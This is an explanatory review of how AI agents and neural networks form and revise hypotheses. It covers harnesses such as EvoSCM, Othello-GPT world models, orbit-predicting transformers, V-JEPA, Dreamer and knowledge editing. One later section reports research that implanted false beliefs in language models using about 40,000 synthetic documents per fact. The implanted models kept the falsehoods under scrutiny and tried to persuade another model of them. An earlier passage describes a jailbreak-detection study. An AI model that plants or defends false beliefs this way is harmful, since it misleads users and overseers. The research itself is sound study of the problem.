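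In tests by Wan and Zhu, AI agents usually responded to the evidence they collected but didn't always collect evidence that could prove them wrong. When Wan and Zhu secretly changed the true cause in a problem and left the initial files alone, the agents' conclusions followed the new cause in 8 of 10 cases. Wan and Zhu also examined 16 runs in which Opus 5.5 scored zero on problems that needed experiments. In seven, it had accepted a mechanism without testing it. In one case, a measurement of sugar in oysters came out about 30 per cent too low. Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out, but it never tested the step that was meant to transfer one microlitre of the sample and delivered only about 70 per cent of that amount. A larger budget for experiments seldom helped.

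None of these three papers repeats the trace labelling, so it is unknown whether the 26 per cent figure would be higher for models from late 2026.

### Harnesses that record hypotheses

Ríos-García and colleagues estimate that the model's reasoning ability accounts for 41.4 per cent of the explained variation in success, and the harness for 1.5 per cent. They conclude that better harnesses alone can't fix the agents' reasoning. But the two harnesses they tested differ mainly in how the model writes down its actions. Unlike two later systems, neither gives the model a separate place to keep or check its hypotheses.

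The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which Takahara and Mizoguchi published in July 2026, is a register of hypotheses and their probabilities. They compared an agent using the register with one that plans, acts and plans again, giving both the same model (GPT-5.5), the same tools and three runs each. The planning agent spent 83 per cent of its steps on tests and none on updating a belief. The agent with the register updated a belief in the step right after a piece of evidence 78 per cent of the time.

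This contrast comes partly from the design, since only one of the agents had a tool for recording beliefs. It also measures what the agents did, not whether their explanations were right. Still, some of the recorded revisions look real. In one task, the agent had to explain how two metals arrange themselves in a family of crystals. It gave a plausible textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, then lowered this to 0.14 after testing. It proposed a refined version at 0.58, which fell to 0.18. It then turned to the influence of a different position in the crystal, which became part of its final rule.

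Evidence never overturned a hypothesis that started above 0.7. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that the agent may have judged these hypotheses well, or it may not have tested them severely. The first explanation has some support, because many of the hypotheses with high starting values were combinations of earlier ones that had already passed tests. Combined hypotheses started at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.35 for entirely new ones.

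The other system comes from Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*, and there the improvement is in the answers themselves. The agent keeps several rival causal models. Each is a diagram of what influences what, with an equation for every influence, and it may include hidden quantities. In each round the agent does the following:

1. It estimates the hidden quantities under each model.
2. It chooses an experiment for which the models' predictions differ most.
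3. It records every model's prediction, then runs the experiment.
4. It describes in words the pattern that a failed model has to account for.
5. It makes the smallest edit that could account for it, starting with the numbers and equations before it adds or removes influences or hidden quantities.
6. It checks the edited model against all earlier experiments and discards it if it no longer fits them.

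Suppose a simulated planet slows down even when it is far from any star. Making gravity stronger might fit the latest run, but it would worsen the fit to earlier runs, so the final recheck would reject that edit. Adding a hidden medium that causes drag might fit all of them. The recheck therefore blocks some of the ad hoc repairs that Popper warned about.

Zhao and colleagues tested the system in simulated worlds with unfamiliar physical laws, against an ordinary agent that used the same model.

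| | GPT-5.4, ordinary | GPT-5.4, EvoSCM | GPT-5.5, ordinary | GPT-5.5, EvoSCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at the first attempt (%) | 1.9 | 38.1 | 7.3 | 56.4 |
| Score for the explanation (%) | 39.8 | 65.3 | 51.6 | 75.1 |
| Experimental episodes used | 1,045 | 736 | 2,206 | 1,685 |

Four other methods of improving an agent from experience solved at most 10.9 per cent with GPT-5.5. The real gain may be smaller than the table shows, because *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), which introduced these worlds, reports 21.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 without any such method. Compared with that figure, EvoSCM's success rate is 2.6 times as high, rather than nearly 8 times, though the two papers may have used different sets of worlds. The GPT-5.5 percentages in Zhao and colleagues' table are consistent with five runs in each of 11 worlds, four of which EvoSCM never solved.

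Even so, GPT-5.4 with EvoSCM did better than GPT-5.5 without it on both figures, which is hard to reconcile with the view that harnesses matter little. The result also fits Gogleva and colleagues' finding that models struggled to work out what each hypothesis predicted. EvoSCM makes the agent write its hypotheses as equations from which predictions can be calculated. The choice of experiments and the recheck against old results may matter just as much.

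Other systems use different methods to keep agents from dropping an explanation too early or holding on to it too long. The harness in *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) drops an explanation only after its second failed prediction, which allows for one failure caused by something other than the explanation. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), the agent must reread its whole record of evidence and rival hypotheses when it first submits an answer, and may then change the answer or run more experiments.

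### Hypotheses that survived the laboratory

The best-known successes of AI in science involve hypotheses that people tested in laboratories. Google's AI co-scientist, which Juraj Gottweis and colleagues first described in 2025, uses several agents based on Gemini to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. It suggested treating acute myeloid leukaemia with drugs that doctors already use for other purposes. Specialists chose some of these drugs for testing, and several slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory.

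In another case, José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London asked the system how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its top answer was that the DNA pieces borrow tails from different viruses. The group had already established this by experiment but had not yet published it. The match is impressive, but the system had access to a 2023 paper in which the group had published part of the mechanism.

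Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, completed more of the research cycle. In 2025 Ali Essam Ghareeb and colleagues asked it for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping certain cells in the retina to clear away debris and suggested drugs that might do so. Scientists tested the drugs on cells, and Robin analysed the results, proposed a follow-up experiment and suggested more drugs. The best of these was ripasudil, a treatment for glaucoma. Nobody had yet shown that it helps patients with dry macular degeneration.

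Robin did use the first results to choose its next hypotheses, but those results were a success, so it didn't have to give up its main idea. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) add in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that people specified the problem and decided what would count as success. These cases are good evidence that AI systems can propose hypotheses that make correct and useful predictions. They are weaker evidence about whether the systems revise their hypotheses, because a system has no reason to change a hypothesis that survives its test.

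*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes an AI system that revised a hypothesis after its experiments failed. The system had proposed detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, by checking whether the model's answers to them were inconsistent. When this didn't work, the system investigated and found that well-trained models refuse in nearly identical words, so their answers look consistent. This is a real revision rather than an excuse because the new explanation also predicts that the method will work worse as safety training improves. The account comes from the people who ran the project, and the resulting paper was only narrowly accepted at a conference for research by AI agents.

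### Can a text predictor theorise against the data?

Some critics think that no such experiments are needed, because a system trained to predict text can't produce a new theory. Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg make this case in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024). They imagine asking a language model about Galileo after training it on everything published by 1633. Most of those texts put the Earth at the centre, so a model that reproduces the most likely text would have done the same. People, they argue, can hold a belief that the available data seem to contradict and then look for new data. Many experts thought that powered flight was impossible, but the Wright brothers used their theory to decide which problems to solve and which experiments to run.

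Bisht and colleagues make a more limited argument about the natural sciences, where an experiment may take months and its result still needs interpretation. They don't claim that AI scientists are impossible, and they accept that the problem is milder in mathematics, where software can check a proof within seconds. Published papers mostly leave out failed attempts, so a model trained on them has few chances to learn when to abandon a hypothesis. Training on human preferences also pushes models towards familiar answers. In the paper's experiment, 12 models from four providers converged on similar hypotheses. Two of the paper's five authors also worked on Ríos-García and colleagues' study, so its agreement with that study is not independent support.

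Bisht and colleagues' most vivid example is Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a diffraction pattern with a fivefold symmetry that crystallographers believed impossible. They think a statistical model would probably have discarded the observation, but this is a guess, since nobody has tested it. Shechtman's colleagues rejected his result for years, so dismissing such evidence wouldn't be unique to models trained to predict text.

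A language model that gives a new theory a very low probability at first may still give it a high one once its context contains ten experiments that support it, as Bayes' rule requires. In Zhang and Li's experiment, more than half of the runs followed the data when it contradicted the textbooks.

Training no longer consists only of predicting text. The reinforcement learning used to train DeepSeek-R1 rewards a correct answer whether or not a person would have been likely to write it. An agent with tools also receives observations that don't appear in any training text. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 26.4 per cent of the unfamiliar worlds at the first attempt and GPT-5.5 solved 21.7 per cent, compared with 0.9 per cent for GPT-5.4 and none for GPT-OSS-120B. All four models were first trained to predict text, so an argument that applies equally to every text predictor can't explain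 the difference in their scores.

The critics' strongest claim, that AI models will never find new knowledge whatever instruments people connect to them, is also the easiest to test. *Can an AI scientist really discover knowledge?*, from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), discusses this claim and proposes a test in which a model would try to uncover hidden, invented rules by designing experiments with fictitious instruments. GPT-6 Astra's results in unfamiliar games are already evidence against the claim, although a critic could answer that people built those games out of familiar ideas.

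A harder test would be to train a model only on texts from before 1982, give it Shechtman's diffraction patterns and let it request more measurements. If it abandoned the rule that crystals cannot have fivefold symmetry, the critics would lose one of their best examples. They would have to agree beforehand that this result would count against their view, just as Popper required theorists to specify in advance what would refute their theories.

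The reply also implies a risky prediction. If checking, tools and reinforcement learning change what models learn, newer models should get better at giving up wrong explanations in the natural sciences, not just in mathematics and games. They should score higher on problems like Wan and Zhu's and follow surprising data nearly as often when the gene names are visible as when they are hidden. If several more generations of models failed to do this while they kept improving at mathematics, the reply would hold only for subjects in which a computer can check the answers.

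## Do networks that predict well hold the right model of what they predict?

Networks that predict well often hold only part of the right model. In experiments published since 2022, networks predicted legal moves in a board game, taxi routes and planetary orbits almost perfectly, but in several cases what they had learned about the board, the streets or gravity was incomplete or incoherent. Training data and set-up made a large difference to what they learned.

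Earlier sections mostly covered hypotheses that a model had written down, but a network can also hold something like a hypothesis in its weights. A network that predicts orbits well could hold one compact law of gravity that gives every orbit, or many shortcuts that each work for some orbits. If it holds the law, one planet that isn't where the network predicted counts against all its forecasts, so a single observation can refute the whole model. The same failure in a network of shortcuts discredits only the shortcut behind that forecast.

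### A board that the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so anyone who has only a list of the moves has to work out every colour change to know which moves are legal next.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million random games of Othello. The network had to predict the next move and never saw the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Li and colleagues then trained another copy without any games that began with one of the opening moves. When tested on those games, it made illegal predictions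 only 0.02 per cent of the time, so it can't simply have memorised games.

The researchers trained a probe to read from the network's activations whether each square on the board was empty, black or white. At best, it misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent for a probe on an untrained network. But the probe was a small neural network, so, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it might have computed the board from the moves by itself.

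Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed that worry with a linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations. The probe was about 75 per cent accurate when it classified discs as black or white, but 99.6 per cent accurate when it classified them as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. This way of representing the board suits a network that predicts moves for both sides.

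Part of a probe's score is easy to get, because the list of moves shows which squares are occupied. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compared the probe's results with how the board would look if no disc ever flipped. Othello-GPT's activations carried more information about the board than that comparison did, most clearly when discs were labelled "mine" and "yours".

To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output for one disc switched colour. If the network relied on its internal board, it should then predict the moves that were legal on the edited board. Its predictions differed from that set by 0.12 moves on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edit also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, where the average was 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding a "mine" or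 "yours" direction to the activations.

This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT has a model of the board and uses it. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on the game and found that the models learned similar features of the board.

### How the network works out the board

A person would replay the game move by move. Othello-GPT can't do that, because it has eight layers and a game can have 60 moves. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found that the network instead applied many rules that each cover a small part of the board. One rule was roughly that if someone has played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to be the opponent's. This is sometimes wrong, and rules in later layers then correct it. The report also found 610 components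 that each responded almost exactly to particular patterns of discs that make a move legal, and others that mostly tracked how far the game had gone. The researchers could not rule out that the network had also learned a single short algorithm.

Nanda and colleagues had already noticed that in the second half of games, the network often computed the legal moves before it had finished computing the board. Few squares are empty by then and many of those are legal, so it may be able to find the legal moves without tracking every disc. Editing the internal board still changed its predictions at that stage, so it apparently used both this shortcut and the board.

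These local rules do not prove that the network has no real model. Readers of the 2024 report objected that a circuit for adding numbers also looks like a mass of small, unrelated operations if it does them all at once, although together they carry out an exact procedure. In a network with so few layers, many parallel rules may be close to the best possible method. A better test is whether the rules together form a consistent account of the game, including positions that were rare in training.

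### Valid routes on an impossible map

In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues ran a test of that kind on networks trained on taxi rides in New York, each described by a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The networks almost always proposed turns that a driver could make.

The researchers then checked whether the networks' answers implied one coherent map. Two routes that end at the same corner must allow the same continuations, so a network that accepts "go north" after one route but rejects it after the other is treating one corner as two. If a network allows exactly the same continuations after routes that end at different corners, it is merging places that a driver has to tell apart. The networks often treated the same corner as different places. When the researchers reconstructed a map from the routes that a network generated, the map contained nonexistent streets, some of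 which would have had to pass over other streets.

Because of its faulty map, a network often failed to find a way to the destination when the researchers occasionally replaced its chosen turn with another legal one. In one case, replacing one turn in a hundred cut the share of valid routes from nearly all to about two-thirds. A network trained on random routes performed much better after detours than those trained on efficient routes, probably because its training data included streets that efficient routes leave out.

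The same researchers found a similar contrast in Othello. According to the summary in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), a network trained on championship games could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced a few of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The network trained on random games did not have this problem. Expert players, like efficient drivers, leave most possibilities unexplored, so training on their games does little to teach a network the rules for those possibilities.

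### What a network treats as alike

A network may use even a consistent model only for the task it was trained on. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks also rely on the right model when they learn something new from a few examples. They call their method an inductive bias probe, though it doesn't read activations. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns over others when the examples fit several.

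Their simplest case is a counter on a line with five positions. It starts at position 1, and each step moves it left, moves it right or leaves it in place. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The test goes as follows:

1. Train a network to predict the next step in many such sequences.
2. Invent a new task by giving each position a random label, 0 or 1.
3. Train a copy of the network further on 100 examples of this task, which is called fine-tuning, and have it label other sequences.
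4. Repeat this for 100 tasks, with a fresh copy each time.
5. For each pair of sequences, count how often the copies gave both the same label.

If the network thinks in terms of positions, "right" and "right, right, left" should get the same label in every task, whatever that label is. Sequences that end in different positions should get different labels in about half the tasks. Vafa and colleagues therefore calculate two scores:

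R = P(same label, given the same position)

D = 1 − P(same label, given different positions)

Both scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. One score alone would be misleading, because a network that labelled everything 0 would get a perfect score on R.

On the line with five positions, every network's top prediction was a legal step. But a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored only 0.48 on R and 0.68 on D. The LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, the trained transformer scored 0.70 on R and 0.62 on D, while a transformer with no previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

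Training taught the transformer a good deal about the Othello board that it could apply to other tasks, so low scores in the Othello comparison don't show that the training was useless. In the same paper, when the new task was to say which player had more discs, the trained transformer was right 95.6 per cent of the time and the untrained one 75.4 per cent.

The scores are more useful for showing which boards the network confuses. It gave more similar answers for two different boards when both allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned another type of network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the correct one. The networks had apparently learned enough about the board for their original task and were less reliable about the rest.

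In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) explain why training would have this effect. Training directly teaches the network to track a disc that affects which moves are legal now, since a mistake about it leads to a wrong prediction. It teaches the network to track a disc that doesn't matter yet only indirectly. The network may need that disc for later predictions, and it uses the same weights at every move, so what it learns where the disc matters carries over to where it doesn't. In their own Othello network, probes were less accurate at reading discs that didn't matter yet.

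### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical force

Vafa and colleagues' main experiment is about planets. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described their orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to falling objects and tides:

F = G m₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The researchers wanted to know whether a network trained only to predict orbits would move from the first kind of knowledge to the second.

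Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in positions in new systems. They then fine-tuned copies of it on 100 small tasks whose answers depended in a simple way on the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The copies often gave similar answers for planets in very different states and different answers for planets in nearly the same state.

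Next they fine-tuned the network to predict the force itself, and its predictions were poor. To see what law they implied, the researchers used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't contain the distance at all. As a check, they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search then found Newton's law in all five samples.

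The paper concludes that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, which may be too strong. According to the appendix, the samples were different selections of predictions from one fine-tuned network. If no short formula fits those predictions, the search may return a different poorly fitting formula for each sample, even though the network computes the same thing throughout. The five formulas do show that the network's predictions didn't follow a simple law.

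This network also could not have calculated the force from the orbit alone, because a planet's path around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's own mass, but the force on it does. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths should reveal both masses. The formula they got from it, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was wrong too, so the missing information about mass can't fully explain the error.

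Three reasoning models from 2025 were given a smaller version of the test: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each was given 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, and had to fill in the missing values without being told that the values were forces. Most of the results were poor. All three models could surely have written down Newton's law if asked, so they had trouble recognising where it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

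### Newton from two positions, Kepler from a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to three choices in this set-up. First, Vafa and colleagues had divided each position coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for two neighbouring intervals are as unrelated for the network as two random words, so it has to learn which places are close together. Liu and colleagues found that the network Vafa and colleagues released had learned this only roughly, representing points on a circle as four blurred clusters. A network that can't represent distance accurately has little chance of finding a law that depends on it.

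Liu and colleagues therefore gave the network positions as ordinary numbers and had it predict the next position in the same form, which is called regression. This caused a second problem, because small errors built up from step to step until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They solved it by adding small random errors to the past positions during training, so the network learned to recover from them.

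The network now predicted orbits well but still didn't represent the force precisely. Whether it did depended on the third choice, the number of past positions in its context. The table shows how well linear probes could recover two kinds of quantity from the activations, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Past positions in context | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
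| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network had apparently learned a Keplerian method, fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along it. With two, it had learned to compute the force at each step, as in Newtonian mechanics.

Two positions are enough because Newton's law is a second-order equation, which means that it determines a planet's acceleration. Anyone who knows where a planet is and how fast it is moving can calculate the rest of its path, and two positions a short time apart give both. If r₀ is the previous position, r₁ the current one and Δt the time between them, the next position is approximately

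r₂ = 2r₁ − r₀ − (Δt)² GM r₁/|r₁|³

where M is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue in a straight line at the same speed, and the last is the pull of gravity. Take GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, the values that Liu and colleagues used, and a planet on a circular orbit that has moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it back by 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. Many different ellipses pass through two points, so a network with such a short context can't get by on drawing a curve through the past. It has to calculate something equivalent to the last term.

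This works only if GM is known. Liu and colleagues set it to 1 for every orbit, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied the star's mass. If the mass were unknown, the network would need at least a third position to estimate GM. The reply also relies on linear probes and doesn't repeat the fine-tuning test, so it is unknown whether the Newtonian network would use the force it computes on a new task.

The result still shows that an ordinary transformer can learn to compute the force without a formula for gravity built into it. But the researchers chose a context of two because they already knew that the law was second-order, so they supplied an important part of the hypothesis themselves. Minimising the network's errors would not have led to that choice. Longer contexts gave more accurate long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to errors in any one of them.

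The Keplerian network isn't a collection of shortcuts either. Its ellipses are a compact model that an observation can refute. In the altered universe from Chauhan's trial, for example, the force falls off as r⁻²·³ and the orbit itself turns. Someone who held Newton's theory could account for this by changing one exponent, but someone who held only the ellipse model would have to discard it, and nothing in it suggests what should replace it.

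### Surprise at impossible events

Meta's V-JEPA learns from video rather than from moves or coordinates. During training, parts of each clip are hidden, and the network predicts an abstract description of what is missing. Another part of the system computes that description from the pixels. The network doesn't predict the pixels themselves, many of which show unpredictable details such as the movement of leaves.

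In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues tested whether V-JEPA had learned some everyday physics along the way. They borrowed a method from developmental psychology called violation of expectation. Babies tend to look longer at a scene in which something impossible happens, such as a toy that vanishes behind a screen, and psychologists take this as a sign that they expected the toy to be there. The researchers measured a network's "surprise" as its prediction error:

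surprise = distance between the predicted description and the actual one

Researchers showed V-JEPA, a network trained to predict missing parts of videos, pairs of similar videos, one possible and one impossible. It passed if its prediction error was greater for the impossible one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. V-JEPA got 98 per cent of the pairs right on one set of videos, IntPhys, but only 66 and 62 per cent on two others. Networks that predicted pixels and language models that took video as input did little better than chance. On IntPhys 2, a harder set that Meta released later, most models scored close to 50 per cent, while people were almost always right. Video models have improved since then, so these scores may be out of date.

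Comparing videos within pairs is important because the size of the prediction error alone doesn't show whether something impossible happened. A busy street can produce a larger error than a quiet scene in which a ball disappears. When the two videos are nearly the same apart from the impossible event, most other causes of error cancel out.

Even then, the error shows only that the prediction and the video disagree, not which expectation was wrong, which is Duhem's problem again. The ball may have ceased to exist, somebody may have removed it, or the film may have a cut. In terms of the five steps at the start, V-JEPA derives a prediction and signals a conflict, but it has no explicit claim to revise.

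Othello-GPT's activations contain a weaker signal of the same kind. Cao and colleagues inserted illegal moves into games and measured how far the activations moved from one turn to the next:

dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖

where zₜ is the activation at move t. By comparing these distances just before and just after a move, they could rank an illegal move above a legal one about 68 per cent of the time. The signal was clearer for a disc that trapped nothing (76 per cent) than for one on an occupied square (60 per cent), though a human player would notice the second mistake first. This is only a correlation, and Cao and colleagues left open whether the network makes any use of it.

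Neither signal changes the network's weights by itself, so V-JEPA would make the same error if it were given the impossible clip again from the beginning. The error has a lasting effect only if a training procedure uses it to change the weights.

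## Can a network revise what is stored in its weights?

Training can revise what a network stores in its weights, but a conversation with a language model normally can't. Researchers can write a new fact into the weights so firmly that the model's replies still support it when a user disputes it. But the same methods also work for false claims, and each addition tends to damage facts stored earlier.

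### Agents that learn from failed predictions

In the Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, a training procedure turns prediction errors like V-JEPA's surprise into changes in the weights. Dreamer learns games and robot tasks from images and rewards. Its world model is a network that turns each image into a short description made of numbers, and it learns in a loop:

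1. The world model predicts the next description and reward from the current description and an action.
2. The agent takes the action.
3. It observes the next image and the actual reward.
4. Software computes the error, which includes the gap between the predicted description and the one computed from the new image.
5. An optimisation procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make that error smaller.

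Dreamer stores its experiences and trains on batches that mix old and new experiences, which helps keep new learning from overwriting old. It then practises on sequences that its world model generates. The version published in 2025 learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings and collected diamonds in Minecraft without human examples.

A world model with a single weight w shows what the adjustment does. Suppose a robot pushes a block at speed u, and the model predicts that the block will slide a distance of wu. After each push, the weight changes by

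new w = w − 0.05 × 2(wu − d)u

where d is the actual distance. With w = 1 and a speed of 2, the model predicts 2, but the block slides 4. The weight rises to 1.4, after another push to 1.64, and eventually to 2, where the prediction is right.

But friction makes the distance grow with the square of the speed, here d = u². At a speed of 3, the model predicts 6, but the block slides 9. Raising w to 3 would correct that prediction but make the one for a speed of 2 wrong. If the robot uses speeds of 1, 2 and 3 equally often, the best compromise is a w of about 2.57, which predicts 2.6, 5.1 and 7.7 instead of 1, 4 and 9. No value of w fits all three speeds, but the procedure only adjusts w, so it can't reject the assumption that distance is proportional to speed.

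A learner can reject the straight line only if it has something to replace it with, so a Bayesian learner that considered only straight lines would get stuck here too. The gradual adjustment isn't the problem, since Bayes' rule also shifts confidence by degrees. A large network has plenty of replacements, because it can bend its curve until it fits all three speeds, and in that sense it does abandon the wrong hypothesis. It may still be badly wrong at a speed of 10, because many curves pass through the same three points.

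### Looking for disagreement

An agent that only pushed at a speed of 2 would never discover its mistake. In 2020 Ramanan Sekar and colleagues introduced Plan2Explore, which gave Dreamer a way to look for gaps in what it had learned. They trained several small predictors on the same experiences, starting from different random weights, and rewarded the agent for reaching situations where the predictors disagreed.

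Suppose five flexible predictors all predict 4 for a speed of 2, but predict 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 for a speed of 3. The variance is 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the agent tries a speed of 3. The world model lets the agent plan to reach situations where the predictors disagree, even if it has never been in them. EvoSCM similarly picks the experiment on which its causal models differ most.

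An agent rewarded for prediction error would be drawn to anything random. It could watch television static forever, because it could never predict the next image accurately. If the agent were rewarded for disagreement among its predictors, the reward for watching static would disappear, because the predictors would soon agree on the average image.

Disagreement among the predictors shows where they lack data, but it doesn't reveal an error they all share. If all five could represent only straight lines, they would end up with nearly the same w and predict the same wrong distances. So an agent should also track errors that don't shrink with more training.

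### Why a correction disappears

If a user tells a language model that a company has moved from Lyon to Lille, the correction lasts only as long as the conversation, because it is in the context, not the weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a model it did well doesn't change its weights either.

To keep the correction in the weights, someone would have to check that it is true, turn it into training data, and update everything that follows from the move without damaging the other information stored there. Saving the correction as a note would avoid most of this work.

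### Changing one fact

Knowledge editing, or model editing, is the deliberate replacement of a fact stored in a model. Researchers may train the model briefly on the new fact, or calculate a direct change to the weights that seem to produce the old answer. It is easy to get the new answer to the original question, so a better test is whether the model also updates other facts that depend on it. For example, if an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the model's answer for the prime minister's wife should also change from Carrie Johnson to Akshata Murty.

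In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 7B on three questions about the consequences of each new fact. After 10 edits, a model trained only on the new facts answered 0.7 per cent of the questions correctly, and one edited directly with MEMIT answered 11.1 per cent. After 1,000 edits, the model trained on the facts answered 4.1 per cent correctly and the MEMIT model 0.6 per cent.

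It is often unclear what else should change when one fact in a model is edited. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve open problems, several of which come from the philosophy of belief revision. For example, an edit that makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots could mean that both are American, both are Canadian, or both come from somewhere else. An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" also comes without a source or evidence, so the model has no basis for accepting or rejecting the claim.

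Another problem is more specific to language models. They are trained to predict a fixed body of text and to give answers that people approve of. Neither task requires a model to work out what else must change when one fact changes, so a few more steps of the same training may not trigger rational revision. Hase and colleagues mention, as contrary evidence, that models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative.

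To get a definite standard, they trained a language model from scratch on sentences about an artificial world in which, for example, attending a school of architecture makes someone more likely to be an architect. They fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences and used it to calculate how much each edit should change every related probability. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from those values. For example, editing someone's education did not properly change the probabilities the model gave for that person's occupation.

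### Implanted beliefs

Edits go deeper when the training text presents the new fact in many different settings. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this with 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B in *Believe It or Not*. For each fact, a language model generated about 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages, and compared this method with a persuasive prompt and with direct editing of the weights.

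One of the false facts was that cakes normally bake at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. The tests included writing software for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Both the prompted models and those trained on documents mostly used the implanted facts in these tasks, but the directly edited models did poorly.

Slocum and colleagues told each model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the false fact over four turns. The prompted models gave up the false belief under this scrutiny, but the models trained on documents mostly kept it and often tried to convince Claude of it.

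Longer reasoning didn't help either. The researchers implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, then instructed it to look for contradictions and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. Its rate of false answers hardly changed. In one case its reasoning included the common advice of 350 °F, but it still gave the false answer of 450 °F, perhaps because the reasoning relied on the same altered weights.

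Blatant falsehoods were less stable. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse-cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model had no settled belief about gravity, in the sense introduced earlier.

Probes gave similar results. An ordinary truth probe classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues trained a stricter probe on Llama 3.1 8B to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. This probe detected most of the falsehoods, but missed every one about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim, since the artificial documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

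These experiments show that training can revise a belief together with many of its consequences, and that a model's own scrutiny is a poor safeguard against false training data. Making a single correction this way takes a lot of resources, and a less demanding version is weaker so far. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model to treat any facts in a special part of its prompt as true. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model gave up the facts more easily when challenged than models trained on documents about them.

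### Training on the model's own conclusions

A model might also find and remove contradictions itself, using its own text as training data. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, studied this with 60 small networks and an artificial language in which every sentence orders two of 200 items, such as "a comes before b". Each network's training texts came from 15 simulated authors, who were each consistent but disagreed with one another.

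A network can become inconsistent by learning from authors who are each consistent. Suppose one author orders three items a, b, c, another orders them b, c, a, and a third orders them c, a, b. Two of the three put a before b, two put b before c, and two put c before a, so a network that learns the majority view on each pair learns a circular order. In some networks, more than 15 per cent of inferences of the form "a before b, b before c, so a before c" failed.

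Betz and Richardson then had each network write texts starting from its strongest beliefs, kept the sentences from the texts to which it assigned the highest probability, and trained it on those sentences and some of the original ones. Over 300 rounds, most networks became considerably more coherent.

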